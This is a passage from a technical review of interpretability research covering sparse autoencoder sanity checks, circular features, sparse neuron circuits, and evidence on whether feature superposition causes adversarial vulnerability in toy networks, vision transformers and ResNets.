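If an SAE found equally meaningful features in an untrained network, its features would reflect the data more than anything the network had learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their model. The SAE still found features for single words such as "file", but the researchers could not make much sense of the others. A network trained on chess games allows a stricter test, because the true position of every piece is known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used SAE features to reconstruct the board. They scored 0.85 out of 1 with the trained network and 0.01 with an untrained one. Linear classifiers trained to read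 the board from the activations scored 0.98, so the SAE features had missed some of the information in the activations.

A second control keeps the trained network but limits what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of the SAE at their random starting values or kept them close to those values. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, these SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, against 0.72. A high score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Other tests do distinguish trained SAEs from these controls. An SAE with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones at changing GPT-2's answer when only a few features could be edited.

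### Features that are not single directions

The toy model and standard SAEs treat each feature as one direction. Engels and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2024 with features for the days of the week and the months, which lie on circles in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Seven days around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so "three days later" is a turn of about 154 degrees. A dictionary of single directions can give each day its own entry, but the entries don't show that the days form a circle.

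Engels and colleagues also tested whether the circle matters for the model's answers. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced only the part of the activations in the circle's plane with values from another question. This had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. They concluded that the plane contains enough information for the task, but this doesn't show that the model calculates by moving around the circle. Prieto and colleagues (2026) showed that compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features can produce a similar circle, so finding a circle doesn't rule out one-dimensional features.

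Bhalla and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs handle curved arrangements like these in Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs used many more directions than the arrangement has dimensions, and each direction responded to a small part of it. The label of one direction can be accurate for that part and still miss the overall structure. Superposition does not depend on single directions, since planes and blocks can also overlap, but the pentagon is too simple a picture of that case.

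### Practical tasks

If SAEs recover the features a network uses, they should help people detect and change those features. In the comparisons the survey covers, simpler methods often do better than SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on SAE features and on the original activations, under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. On average, the classifiers trained on SAE features did worse in every condition.

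Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. They scored the results from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and using SAE features scored 0.165. The SAE score was low partly because the wrong features were chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected features using labelled examples instead of automatic descriptions, and scored close to a standard fine-tuning method but still below prompting.

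SAEs have done better when people did not know in advance which directions to look for. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from short biographies, using data in which gender always predicted profession. On balanced test data, its accuracy for the worst-affected group was 24.4%. They identified 67 SAE features that influenced the classifier, and a person read examples for each and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the worst group rose to 76.0%, while removing 55 random features had no effect. The labels were therefore good enough for this edit, although the person already knew that gender was the problem.

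### Compact circuits made of units

Marks and colleagues also gave one of the main arguments for using SAE features instead of units. They looked for circuits, small sets of connected components that account for a particular behaviour, in a language model with 70 million weights. About 100 SAE features explained most of the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, while it took about 1,500 units to explain half of it.

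Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that much of this gap came from the choice of units. An MLP applies a function to each unit separately to get its activations, then multiplies them by a weight matrix to produce its output. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the output, whose axes aren't special because no such function acts on them. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

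They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" and not "is". The measure m is the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. If the full model has a difference of 4, the circuit alone 3.8 and the fully averaged model 0, faithfulness is 95%. They also averaged the circuit itself and left the rest intact, which should bring the score close to zero if the circuit is complete.

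Testing every possible set of units is impractical, so they scored each unit by how much its activation changes between the singular and plural sentences, multiplied by the gradient of m with respect to that activation. They computed this gradient with the model's non-linear steps held fixed at their values for the sentence. With these scores, about 200 units gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and SAE features no longer had an advantage. Circuits made of units also leave no reconstruction error, whereas Marks and colleagues found that removing the part of the activations their SAEs could not reconstruct severely disrupted the model.

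In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important units and picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions, including units for Texas and for naming a capital. Weakening the Texas units made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling a single "say a capital" unit switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

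A compact circuit can contain units with more than one meaning. If a unit responds to both state capitals and Korean text, its second meaning will not affect how the network answers questions about Dallas, and the circuit will look clean even if the unit's label mentions only capitals.

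## Whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, from 2022

Interference between overlapping features is usually small because few features are active at once. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed that an attacker can make this interference large by slightly changing many overlapping features so that their effects on one readout add up. If so, a "bed" readout could respond to a photograph of a ski resort even though the perturbation adds neither a bed nor any pattern typical of beds.

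### How small changes to overlapping features add up

In the toy model, ignoring the ReLU, the constants b and the allowed range of inputs, a change δ in the feature values shifts the readout of feature i by

Σⱼ ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩·δⱼ,

where Wⱼ is the direction of feature j. If all directions have length 1 and are at right angles, only δᵢ matters, and a change of length 1 shifts the readout by at most 1. If they overlap, the best change is proportional to the list of overlaps ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩, and a change of length 1 shifts the readout by the length of that list.

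For five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, the best attack on the readout of feature 1 looks like this:

| Feature | Overlap with feature 1 | Best change | Contribution to the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.51 | 0.41 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.51 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The total shift is √2.5, or 1.58, and more than half of it comes from features other than feature 1. An attacker who changes only the other four features can still shift feature 1's readout by 1.22.

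The range of the inputs limits some attacks more than others. In the toy data, feature values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker cannot lower an absent feature. To make feature 1 seem present when all five are absent, the attacker can only raise features 1, 2 and 5, which gives a shift of 1.09. To hide feature 1 when it is the only feature present, the attacker can lower it and raise features 3 and 4, which gives a shift of 1.52.

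In a larger layer, the individual changes can be tiny. With 32,768 random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap between two directions is 0.016. The best attack of length 1 changes each of the other features by about 0.005, but together these changes contribute 2.7 of a total shift of 3. Changes of the same size with random signs would contribute about 0.015. The linear explanation of 2014 uses the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of features.

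Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on toy networks trained at different levels of sparsity, using perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. Attacks were hard to find by gradient descent when features were very sparse, because the ReLUs then output zero 99% of the time and pass on no gradient, so the researchers computed the best attack on each feature from the overlaps and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The formula suggests why. If n unit vectors are spread evenly over m dimensions, the vector of overlaps has length √(n/m), so the squared error an attack can cause grows in proportion to n/m.

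More training data would not remove this weakness, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. The hypothesis could also explain why robust networks are less accurate, since they have to give up some features, and why they are easier to interpret, since the remaining features overlap less. It could explain why attacks transfer between networks, if the data leads different networks to arrange their features in similar ways. But Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice, because other explanations also account for adversarial examples. When they briefly tried adversarial training on the toy model, it reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks with 80% of the input's length.

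### Changing superposition and robustness in toy networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was active from 10% of the time to always. To measure superposition, they added up the squared lengths of all feature directions and divided by the number of dimensions. A stored feature has a length of about 1 and a dropped one about 0, so the result is roughly the number of stored features per dimension.

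Their main attack added a little noise to keep the gradient from being zero, then took one gradient step. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The dip may occur because the interference within such a pair is always negative, so the ReLU removes it whenever the other feature is absent. With the attack from 2022, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

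Making features sparser also changes the inputs, so superposition isn't the only difference between these networks. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should work against their result, because fewer ReLUs let a gradient through when fewer features are active. They also tested the reverse direction by training new networks on equal parts ordinary and adversarial loss. At the same sparsity, these networks had less superposition and were less vulnerable than ordinary networks. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

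Adversarial training therefore reduces superposition in this model. This does not show that the reduction makes the network robust, because the training rewards robustness directly and could achieve it in other ways. In fact, the robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others with the same number of features per dimension.

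### A formula for the best attack

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues designed a task in which the correct label is known even after an attack. The input lists evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers and computes a score for each class from them. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct label.

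Let E be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w_s and w_t be the readout directions of the original class s and the target class t. A perturbation δ moves the activations by Eδ, so it raises the lead of t over s by

⟨w_t − w_s, Eδ⟩ = ⟨Eᵀ(w_t − w_s), δ⟩.

Among all perturbations of length ε, the one that raises this lead most is therefore

δ = ε · Eᵀ(w_t − w_s) / ‖Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)‖.

In the trained networks, evidence for a class c moves the activations roughly along that class's readout direction w_c. The attack therefore changes the evidence for class c in proportion to ⟨w_c, w_t − w_s⟩, and it can change the evidence for classes unrelated to s or t.

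Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that each represent three classes in two dimensions. In both, w₁ is (1, 0) and w₂ is (0, 1), but w₃ is (0.71, 0.71) in network A and (0.71, −0.71) in network B. The table gives the best attack from class 1 to class 2, with the changes in evidence before rescaling.

| Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Rise in the lead for a perturbation of length 1 |
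|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 2 |

If the three directions were at right angles, which requires a third dimension, the rise would also be 1.41. The overlap in network A therefore doesn't strengthen this attack, because w₃ overlaps equally with w₁ and w₂. In network B, the overlap makes the attack 41% stronger. Both networks represent three classes in two dimensions, so the degree of compression alone does not determine how vulnerable a network is.

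The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the formula. Their cosine similarity with it was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions. But this is only weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, because the formula in a linear network is the gradient of the lead, so a gradient attack should follow it whether or not the features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also points out that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

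An independent replication in August 2026 supports this caution. It found a similarity of 1.00 in all three settings, apparently because it ran PGD until it reached the best perturbation, whereas the original stopped as soon as the answer changed. The attacks also matched the formula when there were as many dimensions as classes, but there they failed to change the answer. The formula therefore predicts the direction of an attack but not whether it will succeed.

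Varying the amount of superposition gives better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned readout directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Each class score then depends only on the evidence for that class, so a perturbation that changes the network's answer also changes the correct label. When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, robust accuracy fell as the classes became more crowded. The table gives the percentages for attacks of length 0.2.

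| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The number of classes also rises down each column, and more classes could make a network easier to fool even without superposition, but this can't explain most of the drop. In the original results, robust accuracy was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. In the replication, the figures were 18.7% and 70.5%.

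The replication reproduced the main trend but not the effect of width. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that wider networks are more robust at the same number of classes per dimension. In the replication, the wider network was less robust at two classes per dimension, about equal at three, and more robust only at four. The replication trained its networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000 and used a stronger version of PGD, with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The original paper mentions the restarts, but its released code omits them. The original figure of 92.0% for five classes in five dimensions is also hard to reconcile with the report that no attack succeeded in such networks, although some of the errors may be inputs the network misclassified without an attack.

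### Shared geometry and transfer

The formula also suggests why attacks transfer. If a second network differs from the first only by a rotation Q of its activation space, its matrix is QE and its readout directions are Qw. Then

(QE)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = Eᵀ(w_t − w_s),

because QᵀQ cancels. The best attack is therefore the same for both networks, even though no unit in one need resemble any unit in the other. In this linear setting, an attack depends on the angles between features and not on how the features line up with units.

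Stevinson and colleagues tested whether networks with similar angles share vulnerabilities. They trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data:

- **Uncorrelated:** each input value is active independently of the others.
- **Paired:** the classes form pairs, and evidence for one class comes with evidence for its partner.
- **Global:** the classes form a circle, and evidence for neighbouring classes tends to appear together.

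The correlations affected how networks arranged their features. For 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the similarity between two networks' patterns of overlap averaged 0.18 with uncorrelated data, 0.47 with paired data and 0.92 with global correlations. The share of attacks that transferred rose in the same order, from 5% to 33% to 98%. The replication produced the same order, but its figures differed for the paired and global data.

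Stevinson and colleagues explained the similar arrangements by proposing that networks place features that are often active together at right angles, to limit interference between them. In the replication, this happened only when the layer had enough room. In a narrow layer, paired features moved towards each other until they shared a single direction.

This account of transfer is compatible with the earlier ones. Networks trained on the same kind of data may have similar gradients, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, because correlations in the data lead to similar angles between features. The account could also explain why networks trained on separate halves of MNIST shared vulnerabilities, since both halves have much the same correlations. But the toy experiment changes the data and the geometry together, so it doesn't rule out that correlations in the data make attacks transfer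 in some other way.

### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

In an image classifier, researchers can read the directions of the classes from the weights of the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 units just before the ten class scores. For each successful attack from class s to class t, they compared two lists with one entry per class:

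1. the overlap of the class's readout direction with the attack direction, ⟨w_c, w_t − w_s⟩
2. the amount by which the perturbation should raise the class's logit, according to the gradient with respect to the pixels

They left out classes s and t because an attack is designed to affect them. A high correlation between the lists means the overlaps predict how the attack affects the other eight classes.

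| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between the lists | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD, limit 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As the layer widened, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34, and Stevinson and colleagues found the same trend in two other architectures. The correlation could also be high without a narrow layer. In transformers that had none, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

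Part of this correlation follows from how the network computes its scores. The logit for class c is the inner product of w_c with the activations of the narrow layer. With a width of 2, every attack moves these activations within a plane, and this movement determines the changes in all ten logits. Any movement that raises the logit for t and lowers the logit for s will then tend to resemble w_t − w_s, and the two lists will agree. The result shows that overlaps determine which other classes an attack affects, but not that the attack needs those overlaps to succeed.

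The accuracy figures cast more doubt on the hypothesis. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 units reduced the average overlap between classes by four-fifths. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, and it fell from 20% to 15% as a share of accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose much more, from 50.2% to 77.2%, and Stevinson and colleagues cite this difference as evidence that low capacity alone does not explain the vulnerability. The figures also suggest that overlap between classes in the last layer is not the main reason these transformers are vulnerable. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, because the experiment did not change those layers.

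The similar geometry across networks may also depend on which classes they confuse. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the classes spread out almost evenly, in an order that varied between training runs. They attribute the shared geometry of the less accurate networks to confusion between the same classes, such as cats and dogs. If that is right, overlaps between classes should explain less of the transfer between very accurate networks.

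Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but do not claim it is necessary. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, which could be superposition in a network with little capacity and something else in another. Earlier results show that superposition isn't necessary. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a linear classifier that has only one readout and therefore no overlapping features.

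### Sparse autoencoders on robust networks

To test the hypothesis in hidden layers, researchers need to estimate superposition without knowing the features. The toy model's measure does not carry over because it depends on the scale of the weights. The toy model fixes that scale by using the same matrix to compress and rebuild the input. In an ordinary ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's would quadruple the first layer's measure without changing the network's output.

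Gorton and Lewis instead trained SAEs on the outputs of the four stages of public ResNet-18 networks. Other researchers had trained these networks on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and the others against attacks of increasing size. One type of SAE could use only the 8, 16 or 32 strongest directions to reconstruct each activation vector. With the same number of directions, it reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign that those networks had less superposition, and said they could think of no other change that would lower the reconstruction error.

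An SAE may have lower error on the robust network because fewer features are active at once. Suppose a typical activation vector combines 20 features in the ordinary network and 10 in the robust one, with the same angles between features in both. An SAE limited to 8 directions then leaves out 12 features in the ordinary network but only 2 in the robust one. Its error is lower in the robust network, although the features overlap just as much.

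They also counted how many SAE features were active on unaltered images and on adversarial ones.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The last stage had 2.8 times as many active features on PGD images as on unaltered images. One would expect this if an attack works by changing many overlapping features and the effects build up from layer to layer. But FGSM increased the number in the last stage by only 2%. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to PGD being the stronger attack. One could test this by comparing only FGSM and PGD images that fool the network equally well.

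The extra features could also mean that the SAE fits attacked activations poorly. An SAE trained on ordinary activations may need many features to approximate unusual ones, whatever made them unusual. In a preliminary experiment, Stevinson and colleagues attacked CLIP and replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. This restored the right label for only 1% to 11% of the attacked images, depending on the layer, which suggests that SAE features carry most of the adversarial signal. The result doesn't show that the attack works through interference.

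### Counting features by entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction that adversarial training reduces superposition and got mixed results. They estimated the number of features in a layer from how evenly an SAE uses its dictionary:

1. Train an SAE on the layer's activations.
2. Add up each SAE feature's activation over many inputs.
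3. Divide by the total for all features, which gives each feature a share pᵢ.
4. Compute the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and the effective number of features F = e^H.
5. Divide F by the number of units, N. A result above 1 indicates superposition.

Rarely used features add less to F than common ones. For example, F is 4 when four features have equal shares of the total activation, but only 2.6 when one has 70% and the others have 10% each. In a layer with two units, the ratio F/N would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

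Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on 100 toy networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions. The SAE estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights. In a separate test on a small network, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty on activations was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept growing because the SAE split features into finer and finer ones. They therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with the same SAE settings.

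They then trained networks of different sizes against PGD. On tasks with two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, up to twofold. On tasks with ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that is harder to classify than MNIST, shifted towards fewer features.

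In what Bereska and colleagues call the abundance regime, a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, a network with barely enough capacity for its task drops features. Only the scarcity regime fits the prediction from 2022. Some results fit neither pattern. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training often increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it.

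In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training halved the number of features in some early layers but increased it up to fourfold in late ones. The increase disappeared in a network a quarter as wide. The increase at full width seems to contradict Gorton and Lewis, who found signs of less superposition in robust ResNet-18s.

The two measures can disagree even when both are correct. Suppose an ordinary network and a robust network each have a layer of 512 units. The ordinary network has 20 features, all active on every image, while the robust network has 400, only one of which is active on any image. Neither network needs superposition, because each has fewer features than units. An SAE that uses 8 directions at a time can reconstruct the robust network's activations perfectly but not the ordinary network's, so by reconstruction error the robust network seems to have less superposition.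 By entropy, it seems to have more, with up to 400 effective features instead of 20.

The example also shows a limitation of the entropy measure, which ignores the angles between features. Bereska and colleagues report the changes relative to ordinary networks, so a fourfold increase could still leave fewer features than units. The network would then use more features without necessarily having more overlap among them.

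The networks and SAEs differed too. Gorton and Lewis studied ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues studied CIFAR-10, with ten. If the two regimes are real, the same architecture could be in scarcity on ImageNet and in abundance on CIFAR-10, and both results would be right. The scale of the activations may also matter. If adversarial training doubles all activations, the squared reconstruction error quadruples but the penalty only doubles, so an SAE with a fixed penalty will tend to use more features. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations to a standard size before training their SAEs. Bereska and colleagues list no such step in their settings. Computing both measures on the same networks, with the same scaling, would help show which of these differences matters.

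### The objection from network shape

In 2022, Huang and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks are harder to fool than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of weights. The hypothesis seems to predict the opposite, if a narrow layer has to pack its features more tightly than a wide one.

This is a problem for the hypothesis only if narrow layers have more superposition. A deep network can spread its work over more layers, so each layer may need to represent fewer features. Two networks with the same total number of features and units could then have similar amounts of superposition despite their different shapes. Depth might also improve robustness in another way that outweighs the effect of greater superposition. But the result counts against using width alone as a measure of superposition, and against the simple advice to make layers wider.

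A related objection is that a network with more features gives an attacker more to exploit, whether or not the features overlap. The toy experiments only partly address this. Attacks failed when Stevinson and colleagues gave each class its own dimension, but their task has no brittle features, because every input value is real evidence for its class. In photographs, an attacker can also exploit brittle features.

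### What an intervention would have to show

The evidence from real networks is indirect because nobody has yet changed the superposition in their hidden layers while holding everything else fixed. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for doing this. Adversarial training doesn't isolate the effect of superposition, since it also changes which features a network learns and how strongly its output depends on them. The narrow layers in the vision transformers come closer because they changed the overlaps directly, but only those between classes in the last layer.

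Bereska and colleagues suggest limiting superposition through the architecture, for example with an activation function designed to make units respond to single features, and then measuring robustness. For such an experiment to support the hypothesis, it would need to meet several conditions:

- **The overlaps must really shrink.** Reconstruction error and the entropy count can move in opposite directions, so the researchers should confirm the change with more than one measure, including one that takes angles into account.
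- **The network must keep its features and its accuracy.** If it drops the brittle features to make room, it may become more robust for the reason that Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2019, without any role for interference.
- **The lead of the top class must stay in proportion to the logits' sensitivity to other changes.** Otherwise, the network could become more robust simply because its classes are further apart.
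- **Strong attacks must fail more often.** Elhage and colleagues found that sparse features can hide the gradient, so a weak gradient attack could make a network look robust when it isn't.
- **Restoring the overlaps must restore the vulnerability.** This would make it less likely that a side effect of the new architecture caused the improvement.

In the pentagon, removing all overlap reduces the largest shift from 1.58 to 1, so an attacker would need a perturbation 58% longer to get the same effect. With eight evenly spread features per dimension, the perturbation would need to be √8, or about 2.8, times as long. Interference in one layer can feed into the next, as Gorton and Lewis point out, so the combined effect of many layers could be much larger. But the effects of separate layers probably do not multiply in full, since AlexNet amplifies changes far less than the product of its layers'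 amplification limits.

An intervention of this kind could also show whether the vulnerability comes from superposition or from the brittle patterns described in the 2019 account. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues likewise argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with those that decide the class. If they are right, a network that keeps its features but places them at right angles should resist most small perturbations. If the brittle patterns come from the photographs instead, the network should remain vulnerable for as long as it uses them, even when their directions don't overlap.
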